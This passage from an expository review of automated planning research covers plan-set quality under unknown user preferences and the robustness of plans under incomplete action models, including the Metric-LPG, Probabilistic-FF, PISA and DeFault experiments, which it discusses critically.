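For the experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used Metric-LPG, a version of the LPG planner that handles numerical quantities such as cost. In the sequential phase, they changed how it evaluates each repair to an unfinished plan. It estimates the time and cost of the finished plan, computes the ICP of the set with that plan added, and weighs this score against the effort of completing the plan.

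Later work on robots chooses the weights more carefully. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) starts with the weights that count only one criterion, then repeatedly searches at the weight where its bound on the user's possible loss is largest. In the seven-plan example, the two extreme weights give p7 and p1. These tie at *w* = 5/7, and a search at that weight finds p3. Three searches find the whole hull, but two more are needed to confirm that nothing is missing.

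### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues used 20 problems from each of three benchmark domains: ZenoTravel (flying passengers between cities), DriverLog, and Depots (moving and stacking crates). They added costs to the actions. Each method had ten minutes per problem to find up to ten plans. Sampling used ten weights, and the hybrid used three before switching to the sequential phase. They ran each test three times and averaged the scores. They left out the purely sequential method because the hybrid had done better on almost every problem.

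The first experiment tested whether it helps to use what the planner knows about the user. With uniform weights, sampling had a better ICP than LPG-d, the planner that looks for plans with different actions, on 18 of the 20 problems in ZenoTravel, 18 in DriverLog and all 20 in Depots. The hybrid did better than LPG-d on 19, 18 and 20 problems, respectively.

This is good evidence that plans with different actions often don't offer a good range of times and costs. But the comparison favoured the new methods because it scored plan sets by ICP, which those methods were trying to minimise and LPG-d was not. No users took part, so the results can't show that anyone would have preferred the sets with better scores.

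The comparison between sampling and the hybrid was less clear. These are the numbers of problems on which each had the better ICP with uniform weights.

| Domain | Hybrid better | Equal | Sampling better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZenoTravel | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| DriverLog | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Depots | 11 | 3 | 6 |

Nguyen and colleagues also tried triangular distributions that peaked at 0.2 and at 0.8. In DriverLog, the hybrid then did better on only 8 and 9 of the 20 problems, respectively. They suggest that sampling may be good enough when the planner's estimate of the weight is already fairly precise.

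Problem size mattered more. On the last five problems in ZenoTravel and DriverLog, which are generally the largest, sampling did better in 26 of 30 comparisons across the three distributions. Nguyen and colleagues found that the hybrid's first three searches had often used up most of the ten minutes. But in Depots, the hybrid did better in all 15 corresponding comparisons.

The differences could be large in either direction. With uniform weights, the hybrid's score was 20 per cent lower than sampling's on the sixth ZenoTravel problem and 45 per cent higher on the fifteenth. On the fourteenth, the hybrid found more of the plans on the combined hull under all three distributions but had the better ICP under only one. A small set of plans that are each best over a wide range of weights can be better than a larger set whose plans are each best over a narrow range.

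Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that the hybrid's sets respond more to the user's preferences than sampling's do. If that were so, the hybrid's plan costs should fall when the distribution's peak moves from 0.8 to 0.2, because cost then counts for more. Sampling's plan costs tended to fall in all three domains, but the hybrid's did so only in ZenoTravel. In Depots, the hybrid's median cost fell on 4 problems and rose on 11.

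### Is a uniform distribution neutral?

Even a uniform *h*(*w*) makes assumptions about the user's preferences, and they depend on the units of the criteria. Suppose the planner in the seven-plan example records prices in pence instead of pounds. The plans and the hull stay the same, but p7 is now best for 99.5 per cent of the weights, because a uniform distribution now gives even odds that the customer values an hour at less than a penny. The planner would estimate almost no benefit from offering her a faster plan.

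The same issue affects the benchmark scores. On the first ZenoTravel problem, sampling scored 840 with uniform weights, 972 with the peak at 0.2 and 708 with the peak at 0.8. A single plan with a duration of 180 and a cost of 1,500 would have these scores. If that is what sampling found, cost accounted for 750 of the 840 points because its values were larger.

A modeller can avoid this by setting the distribution over the exchange rate, whose meaning people can check. She might say that most customers value an hour at between £5 and £30. The experiments don't show how much an error in *h*(*w*) would matter, because Nguyen and colleagues scored the sets using the same distribution they had given the planner.

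### Preferences that a weighted sum cannot express

The assumption of a fixed exchange rate is harder to repair. Suppose the customer needs the parcel within ten hours and otherwise wants the lowest price. Her best plan is p5, which takes ten hours and costs £12. A planner that offers only the hull gives her p1, p3 and p7. Since p7 is too late, she has to take p3 and pay £15. Deadlines and budgets are common, and neither fits a fixed exchange rate.

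A larger *k* wouldn't help, because p5 can't improve the ICP of a set that contains the hull, whatever the distribution. It also doesn't belong in the best set of any smaller size. If the user would pick p5 for some range of weights, its average value over that range equals its value at the range's average weight. Some plan on the hull is better at that weight, so replacing p5 with that plan would improve the ICP.

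*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robot navigation. A robot must balance the length of its path against how close it comes to obstacles. A path between the obstacles is one reasonable compromise, but no choice of weights in a weighted sum will produce it.

Their alternative is to minimise the largest weighted criterion, which for time and cost is the larger of *w* · time and (1 − *w*) · cost. Under this rule, every plan in the Pareto set is best for some weight. At *w* = 0.545, for example, p5 is best with a score of 5.45, compared with 6.55 for p7 and 6.82 for p3.

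The disadvantage of a weighted maximum is that the best path is harder to compute. Finding the best path on a map takes polynomial time under a weighted sum, which is usually manageable, but the problem is NP-hard under a weighted maximum, so no efficient general method is known. Kalavadia and colleagues also show that the weighted sum can be a poor substitute, because with *n* criteria the path it finds can be up to *n* times as bad as the best one when judged by the weighted maximum.

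Their algorithm relies on the fact that a path can be off the hull even when each of its stretches is on the hull for its own part of the journey. It repeatedly replaces a stretch with one found by an ordinary weighted sum. In simulations it matched the quality of earlier planners for the weighted maximum and was 10 to 100 times as fast. It takes the weights as given, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown weights. But the more general IPF allows any value function, so a planner could average over weights using the weighted maximum instead of the sum, and plans such as p2 and p5 would then count.

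ICP still assumes that the planner knows all the criteria. If the customer also cares about careful handling, two plans with the same time and price may be very different to her, but ICP gives no value to adding the second. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* deals with preferences that are private or too complex to model. It looks for a small, diverse set of behaviours that are all nearly optimal for the known objective. It uses variety, as in the case where nothing is known, but only to cover what the known objective leaves out.

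### Keeping options open until the weights arrive

Some recent work assumes that the user will eventually state her weights, and studies what the planner should do before then. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, considers a dispatcher who must reserve loading bays before learning how a customer values time, fuel and careful handling. Once the weights are known, the dispatcher can choose any reserved bay and plan the rest of the route freely. The aim is to reserve as few bays as possible without losing value, whatever the weights turn out to be.

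Yang proves that a set of first actions includes the start of an optimal plan for any weights exactly when the plans that begin with those actions reach every corner of the convex hull. In one example with four bays and two criteria, the hull is a rectangle. No single bay leads to all four corners, but two well-chosen bays together do. Unlike ICP, this condition doesn't require *h*(*w*), because the guarantee covers all weights, however unlikely.

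Even with two criteria, finding the smallest set with this guarantee is NP-complete, and the number of corners on the hull can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. A planner therefore can't always offer the whole hull. *Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* instead looks for the smallest set that comes within a chosen accuracy of the Pareto set or of its convex version.

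A planner may also not fully know what its actions do. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) describes a program that collects data from a simulator and can then produce a nearly optimal policy for any weights the user chooses, without running the simulator again.

Both approaches eventually need the user to state her weights. Choosing from a set of finished plans is easier for her, since she only has to recognise the one she likes, but it may also reveal less about her. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which estimates the weights themselves by asking questions, points out that a small possible loss on one set of options doesn't mean that the weights are accurate, and generally doesn't carry over to another set. A customer who picks p7 has told the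 planner only that she values an hour at less than about £2, which may not be enough to determine the best plan for her next parcel.

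## Measuring a plan when the action model is incomplete

The courier's customer could choose among finished plans because every plan was sure to deliver the parcel. If the action model has gaps, the planner can't determine which plans will work, and the customer usually can't either. Before recommending a plan, the planner needs a measure of how likely the plan is to reach its goal, given what the modeller knows and doesn't know about the actions.

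### Annotations and candidate models

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller add three kinds of annotation to an action. A *possible precondition* is a statement that the action may require to be true. A *possible add effect* is a statement the action may make true, and a *possible delete effect* is one it may make false. Each annotation's weight, between 0 and 1, is the modeller's estimate of the probability that the precondition or effect is real. The default weight is 1/2.

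In the gripper example, the modeller expresses her doubt about heavy balls by marking "ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do add a second doubt in a later version of the paper under the same title. The modeller doesn't know whether anyone has cleaned the gripper, so she marks "ball is dirty" as a possible add effect. Each annotation may or may not be real, so there are four *candidate models*. In general, *K* annotations give 2ᴷ candidate models, which together form the *completion set*. One candidate is assumed to be the true model.

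The modeller annotates the general description, "pick up ball *b* in room *r*", so one annotation covers every ball and room and gives two candidate models. With ten balls and two rooms, annotating each filled-in action separately would take 20 annotations and give about a million candidate models. The 2011 paper also describes intermediate annotations. The modeller can restrict a possible precondition to room A, or say that it depends on the room without knowing how. In the second case, with two rooms, the precondition may apply in A, in B or in both.

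Garland and Lesh (2002) introduced the idea of annotating an incomplete model in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*. In their approach, the modeller lists what an action does *not* rely on, make true or make false, rather than what it might, and anything she hasn't ruled out remains possible. Weber and Bryce point out in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* that every feature of an action is known, possible or impossible, so any two of these lists determine the third. It makes sense to write whichever list is shorter.

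If the modeller writes nothing, Garland and Lesh's system treats every action as suspect, while Nguyen and colleagues' system treats the model as complete. Garland and Lesh's default is safer because it allows for omissions that nobody suspected, but it leaves a huge number of possibilities open. In the gripper example from the start, with three actions, one ball and two rooms, each action could have any of six statements as a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect. That makes 54 possible entries, of which the original table fills 14. Marking the other 40 as possible would give 2⁴⁰ candidate models, or about 1.1 trillion.

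The default weight of 1/2 suits a short list of real doubts, so it would also make no sense there. Three of the possible preconditions for picking up the ball are false at the start, so the robot would have only a 1/8 chance of picking it up.

### Counting risks

Garland and Lesh judged a plan by its *risks* rather than by probabilities. A risk is a place where a gap in the model could make the plan fail, and there are four kinds.

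| Risk | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible clobbering | an action undoes something that a later action or the goal needs | moving to B shakes the ball out of the gripper |
| Open precondition | an action has an unlisted precondition that is false at the time | picking up requires a light ball, and this one is heavy |
| False precondition | the model already implies that a listed precondition will be false | the robot puts down a ball that it isn't holding, according to the model |
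| Hypothesised effect | the plan relies on an effect that the model doesn't list | the goal is to have the light on in B, and the robot hopes that moving there will switch it on |

A plan that is correct according to the model can have only the first two kinds. The other two occur only in plans that would fail if the model were complete, and these plans are worth considering only when no better plan exists.

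Garland and Lesh's program finds the risks in a correct plan by working backwards from the goal with a list of the statements that earlier actions must make true. At each action, it crosses off the statements that the action makes true and records a risk for each remaining statement that the action might make false. It records another risk if the action's preconditions may be incomplete, then adds the known preconditions to the list. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan and the size of the model. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks can't fail if it works according to the model and everything listed in the model is true.

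Their method can choose between plans that an ordinary planner would rate equally. Suppose a plan has two actions that can go in either order, and only one has a listed precondition, which already holds. Starting with that action is safer, because the other one might undo the precondition. The method can also favour a longer plan if the extra action restores a condition just before the robot needs it.

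Garland and Lesh tested this on artificial problems in which they hid some preconditions and delete effects from the planner. In the first experiment, the plans differed only in the order of seven actions. Of all 195,254 plans, 76.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 87.6 per cent of the tenth with the fewest risks. In the second experiment, the plans used different actions, and the figures were 74.7 and 85.4 per cent. Counting risks clearly helped, but the problems suited this method because Garland and Lesh hid features at random and gave the actions the same number of preconditions on average, so one risk was about as serious as another. They had first tried altering standard benchmarks, but even small omissions made almost every plan fail.

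Nguyen and colleagues object that the four risks have only "tenuous heuristic connections" with the chance of success. A simple count gives a remote possibility the same weight as a near certainty. If one plan has a single risk that is 90 per cent likely to ruin it and another has three independent risks of 5 per cent each, the first plan ranks higher, even though its chance of success is 10 per cent and the other's is 86 per cent. Garland and Lesh also allow a different weight for each kind of risk, but this doesn't help when both plans have risks of the same kind.

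Garland and Lesh acknowledge a related problem. A plan can succeed where another fails, even if it has all the other plan's risks and more, because one of its extra actions may have an unlisted effect that repairs the damage.

### Robustness

Nguyen and colleagues measure the chance of success directly. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches its goal:

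R(π) = Σ Pr(*D*), summed over every candidate model *D* in which π succeeds.

The annotations are assumed to be independent, so the probability of a candidate model is a product with one factor per annotation. The factor is *w* if the precondition or effect is real in that model and 1 − *w* if it isn't. Suppose the modeller gives the light-ball precondition a weight of 0.7 and the dirt effect a weight of 0.2. The model in which the gripper lifts only light balls and keeps them clean has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A plan to carry a heavy ball to room B has a robustness of 0.3, and the same plan for a light ball has a robustness of 1. The dirt effect doesn't change either value, because the goal doesn't involve dirt.

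A robustness of 1 is a guarantee only if the true model is in the completion set.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the definition with two actions and three statements, p1, p2 and p3. At the start only p2 is true, and the goal is to make p3 true.

| Action | Known precondition | Possible precondition | Known add effects | Possible add effect | Possible delete effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | p1 | p2, p3 | none | none |
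| a2 | p2 | none | none | p3 | p1 |

The plan is a1 followed by a2. Three annotations give eight candidate models. The last two columns of the next table show the result under two assumptions about failed actions. Under the *generous* assumption, a failed action changes nothing and the robot continues with the next one. Under the *strict* assumption, one failed action makes the whole plan fail.

| Model | a1 requires p1 | a2 adds p3 | a2 deletes p1 | Generous | Strict |
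|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | succeeds | fails |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | fails | fails |
| 4 | yes | no | no | fails | fails |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 6 | no | yes | no | succeeds | succeeds |
| 7 | no | no | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| 8 | no | no | no | succeeds | succeeds |

In models 5 to 8, a1 achieves the goal by itself. In models 1 to 4, a1 fails because p1 is false at the start. On the generous reading, a2 still runs, since p2 was true from the beginning, and it achieves the goal in the two models where it adds p3. The plan therefore succeeds in six of the eight models. With equal weights, its robustness is 3/4.

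Suppose the modeller is fairly sure that a1 requires p1 and gives that annotation a weight of 0.9. Models 1 to 4 then each have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and models 5 to 8 each have 0.025. The robustness falls to 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.55. On the strict reading, only models 5 to 8 count, so the robustness is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.10 with the 0.9 weight.

The example also supports the objection to counting risks. Under Garland and Lesh's method, a1 alone and a1 followed by a2 each have one risk, the open precondition of a1. But if a failed action changes nothing, as they also assume, the first plan has a 0.10 chance of success and the second has a 0.55 chance.

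### What happens when an action fails

Classical planning usually uses the strict reading. Nguyen and colleagues adopted the generous reading because a planner with an incomplete model should expect some actions to fail, and on the strict reading it can't protect a plan by adding backup actions. Nguyen's dissertation covers both readings and notes that a plan's strict robustness is never higher than its generous robustness. If a plan succeeds on the strict reading, none of its actions failed, so it runs the same way and succeeds on the generous reading too.

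The choice between the generous and strict readings can change which plan is better. In the eight-model example with the weight of 0.9, a2 alone has a robustness of 0.5 under either reading. A generous planner would choose a1 followed by a2, which raises the robustness to 0.55. A strict planner would leave out a1, because including it lowers the robustness to 0.10.

The difference is greater for a plan that tries two methods. Suppose the robot can lift the ball or push it along the floor. Lifting may require a light ball and pushing may require a smooth floor, but here the ball is heavy and the floor is rough. The robot first tries to carry the ball to room B, then returns to A and tries to push it. With equal weights, the generous robustness is 3/4, since the plan fails only if both preconditions are real. The strict robustness is zero. If lifting fails, the plan fails. If lifting succeeds,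 the plan still fails when the robot returns to push a ball that is no longer in A, even though the ball is already in B.

Nguyen leaves the choice to the user, who may want the robot to stop and plan again after a failure or to carry on. For a real robot, I think the choice depends mainly on what a failed attempt does to the world. The generous reading suits a gripper that can't lift a ball and leaves it where it was. It's too optimistic if the gripper drops the ball down the stairs, because the backup then starts from a situation the planner didn't consider. The strict reading suits a machine that shuts down after an error, or a task in which carrying on would do harm, such as heating a flask after a laboratory robot has failed to add the solvent.

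Many robots stop after a failure and make a new plan. For them, strict robustness is the probability that the first plan runs without interruption, which may be much lower than the probability of eventually reaching the goal. Weber and Bryce use both readings for such robots. Their planner uses the strict one while it searches, because this lets it track every possible cause of failure up to each step. Their agent, which carries out the plans, assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged. In *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, Garland and Lesh (2002) extended their method to robots that alternate between planning and acting, so that it takes past and current sensor data into account.

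### How hard robustness is to compute

The obvious way to compute robustness is to simulate the plan in every candidate model and add up the probabilities of the models where it succeeds. At a million simulations a second, this takes about one second for 20 annotations, 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Nguyen instead translates the plan into a logical formula that is true in exactly the candidate models where the plan succeeds. In the eight-model example, let *x* mean that a1 requires p1, and let *y* mean that a2 adds p3. The formula is "not *x*" on the strict reading and "not *x*, or *y*" on the generous one. Existing programs can add up the probabilities of all the ways to make a formula true, a standard problem called *weighted model counting*. With the weight of 0.9, the generous formula is false only when *x* is true and *y* is false, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 ×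 0.5 = 0.55, as before. The possible deletion of p1 doesn't appear in the formula because nothing after a2 needs p1.

For longer plans, the generous formula also needs variables for which actions take effect and which statements hold after each step. The annotations determine the values of these extra variables, so the variables don't add solutions. The strict formula needs only the annotations, since every action must succeed.

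Weber and Bryce give an example with three actions and five annotations, which allow 32 candidate models. Their formula describes when the plan fails. It fails if the first action really has its possible precondition, which is false at the start, or if that action deletes a statement the second needs. It also fails if the second action deletes a statement and the third requires it. If all the models are equally likely, the plan succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, or in six of the 32. The fifth annotation, a possible add effect, makes no difference because another action is certain to supply the same statement.

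That calculation is easy because the three causes of failure involve different annotations. But *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports that computing robustness is #P-complete in general. Problems in the class #P involve counting solutions, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest of these. They are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, which require only deciding whether a solution exists, and nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

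Nguyen's proof applies to both readings, even when every weight is 1/2. It starts from a problem known to be #P-complete, which is to count the ways to set variables so that every condition in a list, such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂" and "*x*₂ or *x*₃", is true. For each variable, Nguyen creates an action that may make a certain statement true. For each condition, he creates an action that requires this statement, makes it false and achieves one of the goals. Before each condition's action, the plan runs the actions for the two variables in that condition. With the two conditions above, the plan succeeds in five of the eight candidate models, and there are likewise five ways to satisfy both conditions.

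Finding one solution to such a problem is trivial, because setting every variable to true always works. A planner may therefore quickly determine that a plan works in some candidate model but have no quick way to count the models in which it works.

Robustness is still usable in practice, because the result concerns exact answers in the worst case and many plans involve only a few of the annotations. A planner can also estimate robustness by simulating the plan in randomly chosen candidate models. With 10,000 models, the standard error is at most 0.005 however many annotations there are, which is accurate enough for most decisions about a single finished plan. Computing time is more of a problem during the search, when the planner has to evaluate a great many unfinished plans, so *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) replaces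 the exact value with lower and upper bounds.

### Annotations that depend on each other

The definition of robustness works for any probability distribution over the candidate models. The planner assumes independence only so that it can calculate the distribution from one weight per annotation, and this can be a poor assumption. For example, if a robot has two grippers and each has a 1/2 chance of being unable to lift heavy balls, the two failures may not be independent.

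| Plan | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Try one gripper, then the other if it fails | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Lift a heavy ball with each gripper | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the grippers have the same design and the doubt is about the design, the second column is correct. A planner that assumes independence then overestimates the value of the backup and underestimates the plan that needs both grippers. (The first row uses the generous reading.)

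The modeller can fix this example by writing one general description for both grippers, with a single annotation. Partial dependence is harder to describe. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an action that has a certain precondition whenever another action has a certain effect. To allow for every kind of dependence among *K* annotations, the modeller might have to supply 2ᴷ − 1 probabilities instead of *K*.

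Bayesian networks, which describe how uncertain facts depend on each other, can often reduce that number. Nguyen and colleagues didn't use them because the networks would still require much more knowledge from the modeller, and the method is for modellers who don't have full knowledge. However, in their reply to reviewers for the NeurIPS conference, they said that their approach could in principle handle dependent annotations, because the planner they used already accepts Bayesian networks as input.

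One of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that ignoring constraints between effects could bring "wrong" models into the count. This can easily happen. Suppose the modeller lists "ball is dirty" as a possible add effect of picking up and "ball is clean" as a possible delete effect. Her only doubt is whether picking up the ball makes it dirty, but the planner counts four candidate models. In one of them, a clean ball ends up both clean and dirty, and in another it ends up neither. With the default weights, these two impossible models have half the total probability.

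*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) avoids the assumption by weighting each complete candidate model instead of each annotation. The modeller's single doubt about the dirty gripper would then need only two candidate models, one in which the ball stays clean and one in which it gets dirty. The weights can represent any dependence, but the planner has to list every candidate model, so the method is practical only when there are few of them.

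## Finding plans that work under many possible action models

A planner can use robustness to score a finished plan, but it still has to find a plan with a high score. In Nguyen and colleagues' approach, the user sets a threshold ρ, such as 0.8, and the planner looks for any plan whose robustness is at least ρ. To find the most robust plan, a program can raise the threshold step by step until no plan reaches it.

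Their first method translates this task into *conformant probabilistic planning*, which existing planners could handle. Here the initial state is uncertain, but the probability of each possibility is given, and the robot observes nothing while it acts. The planner must find one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability.

### Turning unknown actions into an unknown initial state

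A missing fact about an action stays the same throughout the plan, so a planner can treat it as one more unknown fact about the world that no action changes. Translating the problem this way takes four steps.

1. Add a hidden fact for each annotation, such as "picking up requires a light ball".
2. Replace the known initial state with one possible initial state for each candidate model. These states differ only in their hidden facts, and each has the probability of its model.
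3. Rewrite each action so that its effects depend on the hidden facts.
4. Keep the goal, and require the plan to reach it with probability ρ or more.

The third step uses *conditional effects*, which are changes that happen only if certain conditions hold when the robot acts. In the gripper example, "ball is light" is a possible precondition of picking up and "ball is dirty" is a possible add effect, so the translated action has four conditional effects. The probabilities below use the earlier weights of 0.7 for the precondition and 0.2 for the add effect.

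| Hidden facts | Probability | Extra condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs a light ball, dirties it | 0.14 | ball is light | robot holds the ball, ball is dirty |
| needs a light ball, keeps it clean | 0.56 | ball is light | robot holds the ball |
| lifts any ball, dirties it | 0.06 | none | robot holds the ball, ball is dirty |
| lifts any ball, keeps it clean | 0.24 | none | robot holds the ball |

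All four rows also require the known preconditions that the robot and the ball are in the same room and the gripper is empty. If the ball is heavy, only the last two rows can apply. Their probabilities add up to 0.3, which is the robustness of that plan. In the other two cases, under the generous reading, nothing happens and the plan continues.

The translation must also turn each action's known preconditions into conditions on its effects, leaving the action itself without preconditions. Otherwise, a conformant planner would allow an action only if its preconditions held in every state the robot might be in. After trying to pick up a heavy ball, the robot holds it in some of those states but not in others, so the planner would never allow "put down the ball", which requires holding it.

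Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan has robustness of at least ρ if and only if its translated version reaches the goal with probability of at least ρ. The proof pairs each candidate model with the initial state that represents it. Starting from that state, each translated action has the same effect as the original action in that model, so the ordinary facts agree after every step.

The drawback of the translation is that it can make actions very large. An action with *n* annotations needs 2ⁿ conditional effects, because the planner's input format requires the conditions to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. Ten annotations on one action require 1,024 effects, and twenty require over a million. Twenty annotations spread evenly over ten actions require only 40 effects in total, although there are about a million possible initial states either way. Nguyen explains that the translation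 can also handle the strict reading, but each action then needs further effects that send the robot to a dead end whenever a precondition fails.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* uses a similar translation with one hidden fact for each complete candidate model.

### Robots that may not lift heavy containers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the translation by running Probabilistic-FF, a planner by Domshlak and Hoffmann, for up to 15 minutes per problem. In their version of Logistics, two cities each have three heavy containers downtown, and the plan must swap the containers between the cities by truck and aeroplane. Robots load the trucks. Each of *m* manufacturers supplies one robot per city, and there is a 0.7 probability that a manufacturer's robots can't load heavy containers.

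If the plan tries robots from *k* manufacturers on every container, its chance of delivering any one container is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The chance of delivering all six is the same, because a manufacturer's robots either all work or all fail. A plan that relied on one manufacturer in the first city and another in the second would succeed only if both manufacturers' robots worked, which has a probability of 0.09.

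| Manufacturers | Best possible robustness | Plan for threshold 0.3 | Plan for threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 32 actions, 11 s | none exists |
| 2 | 0.51 | 36 actions, 26 s | 42 actions, 42 s |
| 3 | 0.66 | 40 actions, 58 s | 50 actions, 108 s |
| 4 | 0.76 | 44 actions, 122 s | 58 actions, 253 s |
| 5 | 0.83 | 48 actions, 246 s | 66 actions, 551 s |

With five manufacturers, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 to 66 actions and increased the planning time from about 246 to 551 seconds. Raising the threshold further, up to 0.8, changed almost nothing, because the plan for 0.4 already used robots from all five manufacturers.

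Two manufacturers would have been enough for 0.4, although Nguyen and colleagues mention three. Their formula gives 0.51 for two, and the planner found a 42-action plan for the 0.4 threshold with only two manufacturers. The planner used more robots than necessary because the translation ignores the cost of actions.

The table also shows that irrelevant uncertainty can slow planning considerably. One manufacturer is enough for a threshold of 0.3, yet the planning time roughly doubled with each manufacturer added. Even the largest problem had only 32 candidate models.

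The second test used two satellites that take images. Each satellite has one instrument for each lens material, and a flawed material spoils every image from the instruments that use it. The materials have weights that rise from 0.25 for the first to 0.45 for the fifth. Nguyen and colleagues describe these weights as the probability of a flaw, but their results fit only if the weights are the probability that the material is sound. With one material, for example, the planner proved that no plan could reach a 0.3 probability of success, but a 0.25 probability of a flaw would have allowed 0.75.

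With three materials, the plan grew from 10 actions at a threshold of 0.3 to 37 at 0.5 and 53 at 0.6, as the planner added instruments made of different materials. Planning time rose from 0.1 seconds to 25.5 and then 216.7. At 0.7, the planner found a plan with four materials in 462 seconds but ran out of time with five, although the plan for four would still have worked with five.

Both tests had backups built in. Nguyen and colleagues also tried placing annotations at random in four standard benchmarks, and the planner struggled to reach a given robustness threshold in time. They report no figures, but explain that random annotations often leave the planner few ways to make an unfinished plan more robust. A planner can use a backup, such as a second robot, only if the domain contains one. If every way of reaching the goal depends on the same doubtful fact, no search will find a safer plan.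 In their 2017 journal paper, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the translation seems limited to small problems.

### PISA: searching with bounds on robustness

The planner in Nguyen's dissertation, PISA, works directly on the annotated model. It first looks for any plan with a robustness above zero. Each time it finds a plan, it searches for a more robust one, until time runs out. While searching, it assumes that possible add effects happen and ignores possible preconditions and delete effects. According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most planners for incomplete models make these optimistic assumptions. Because of them, the search doesn't exclude any plan that works in at least one candidate model, but PISA still compares plans by their robustness.

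PISA uses two quick estimates to avoid calculating robustness exactly at every step. Under the strict reading, a plan's success depends on a list of conditions, such as "at least one of these two actions really adds the statement". A possible add effect that turns out to be real can only make these conditions easier to meet, and a possible precondition or delete effect that turns out to be real can only make them harder to meet. Learning that one condition holds therefore never makes another less likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives a *lower bound* on robustness.

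For the *upper bound*, PISA groups the conditions so that different groups share no annotations. A group can't be more probable than its least probable condition, so PISA takes the lowest probability in each group and multiplies these together.

In the earlier example, the conditions are "*x*₁ or *x*₂" and "*x*₂ or *x*₃", and each variable has a probability of 1/2. Each condition has a probability of 3/4, so the lower bound is 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.56. The conditions share *x*₂ and form one group, so the upper bound is 0.75. The exact robustness is 5/8, or 0.625. If the threshold is 0.8, PISA can reject this plan without an exact calculation. If it is 0.6, the upper bound does not rule the plan out, so PISA calculates the robustness exactly and accepts the plan.

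PISA uses the lower bound to guide its search. To estimate a state's distance to the goal, it builds a plan for the usual simplified problem, in which true facts stay true. It adds an action to this plan if the action is needed to meet a known precondition or raises the lower bound. It stops when the bound exceeds the threshold. The estimate is the number of added actions, so a higher threshold can increase the estimate for the same state. PISA then tries random sequences of actions until one leads to a state with a lower estimate.

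These bounds don't work under the generous reading, where a failed action can help. If an action would delete something the goal needs, the plan is better off when an unmet precondition makes the action do nothing. PISA therefore isn't a faster way to solve the Logistics problem above. Under the strict reading, a second robot can't serve as a backup, so robustness in that problem can't exceed 0.3. PISA has to improve robustness in other ways, such as choosing actions with fewer uncertainties or making a possible precondition true before the robot might need it.

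### How PISA compared with DeFault

Nguyen compared PISA with DeFault, Weber and Bryce's planner for incomplete models. For each of several standard domains, he created 215 incomplete versions with up to five annotations of each kind, and used ten problems per version. He also used 300 printer problems distributed with DeFault. Every annotation had a weight of 1/2, the only value DeFault accepts, and each planner had 15 minutes per problem.

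| Domain | PISA's plan more robust | PISA's plan at least as robust | Average ratio of robustness, PISA to DeFault | PISA faster when equally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freecell | 55.8% | 61% | 8,070 | 72 of 95 |
| Parcprinter | 61.1% | 65% | 166 | 8 of 10 |
| Rover | 45.8% | 53% | 1.8 | 103 of 113 |
| Satellite | 46.1% | 60% | 136 | 281 of 309 |
| ZenoTravel | 56.4% | 78.5% | 899 | 329 of 415 |

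PISA did better overall, though DeFault won slightly more often in Rover. On problems where the two planners' best plans were equally robust, PISA was on average 30 to 1,665 times as fast, depending on the domain.

The robustness ratios are less impressive than they look. With weights of 1/2, each extra independent doubt that must be resolved in a plan's favour halves its robustness, so a plan that avoids 13 such doubts is 8,192 times as robust. Since robustness can't exceed 1, a ratio of 8,070 means some of DeFault's plans had less than a one in 8,000 chance of success. PISA's plan could be thousands of times as robust and still be very likely to fail. Averaging the ratios also favours whichever planner is in the numerator. If PISA's plan were 100 times as robust on one problem and a hundredth as robust on another, the average ratio would be about 50.

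Nguyen also tested whether the improvement came from using robustness to estimate distance. He compared PISA with an otherwise identical version that ignored the annotations in this estimate. PISA found the more robust plan on 61 to 84 per cent of problems in five domains, and the less robust one on at most 8.3 per cent. But in Freecell it did worse on 53.1 per cent and better on only 12.4 per cent, and the results for Parcprinter were similar. PISA had beaten DeFault in both of these domains, so its advantage there may owe more to the random search than to the new estimate. The evidence is indirect, because the annotations applied to general action descriptions in this test and to individual filled-in actions in the comparison with DeFault.

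### Errors in action models written by language models

Nguyen's experiments made parts of a correct model uncertain. Researchers now also use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to write action models from descriptions in ordinary English. The output is usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard format for planners.

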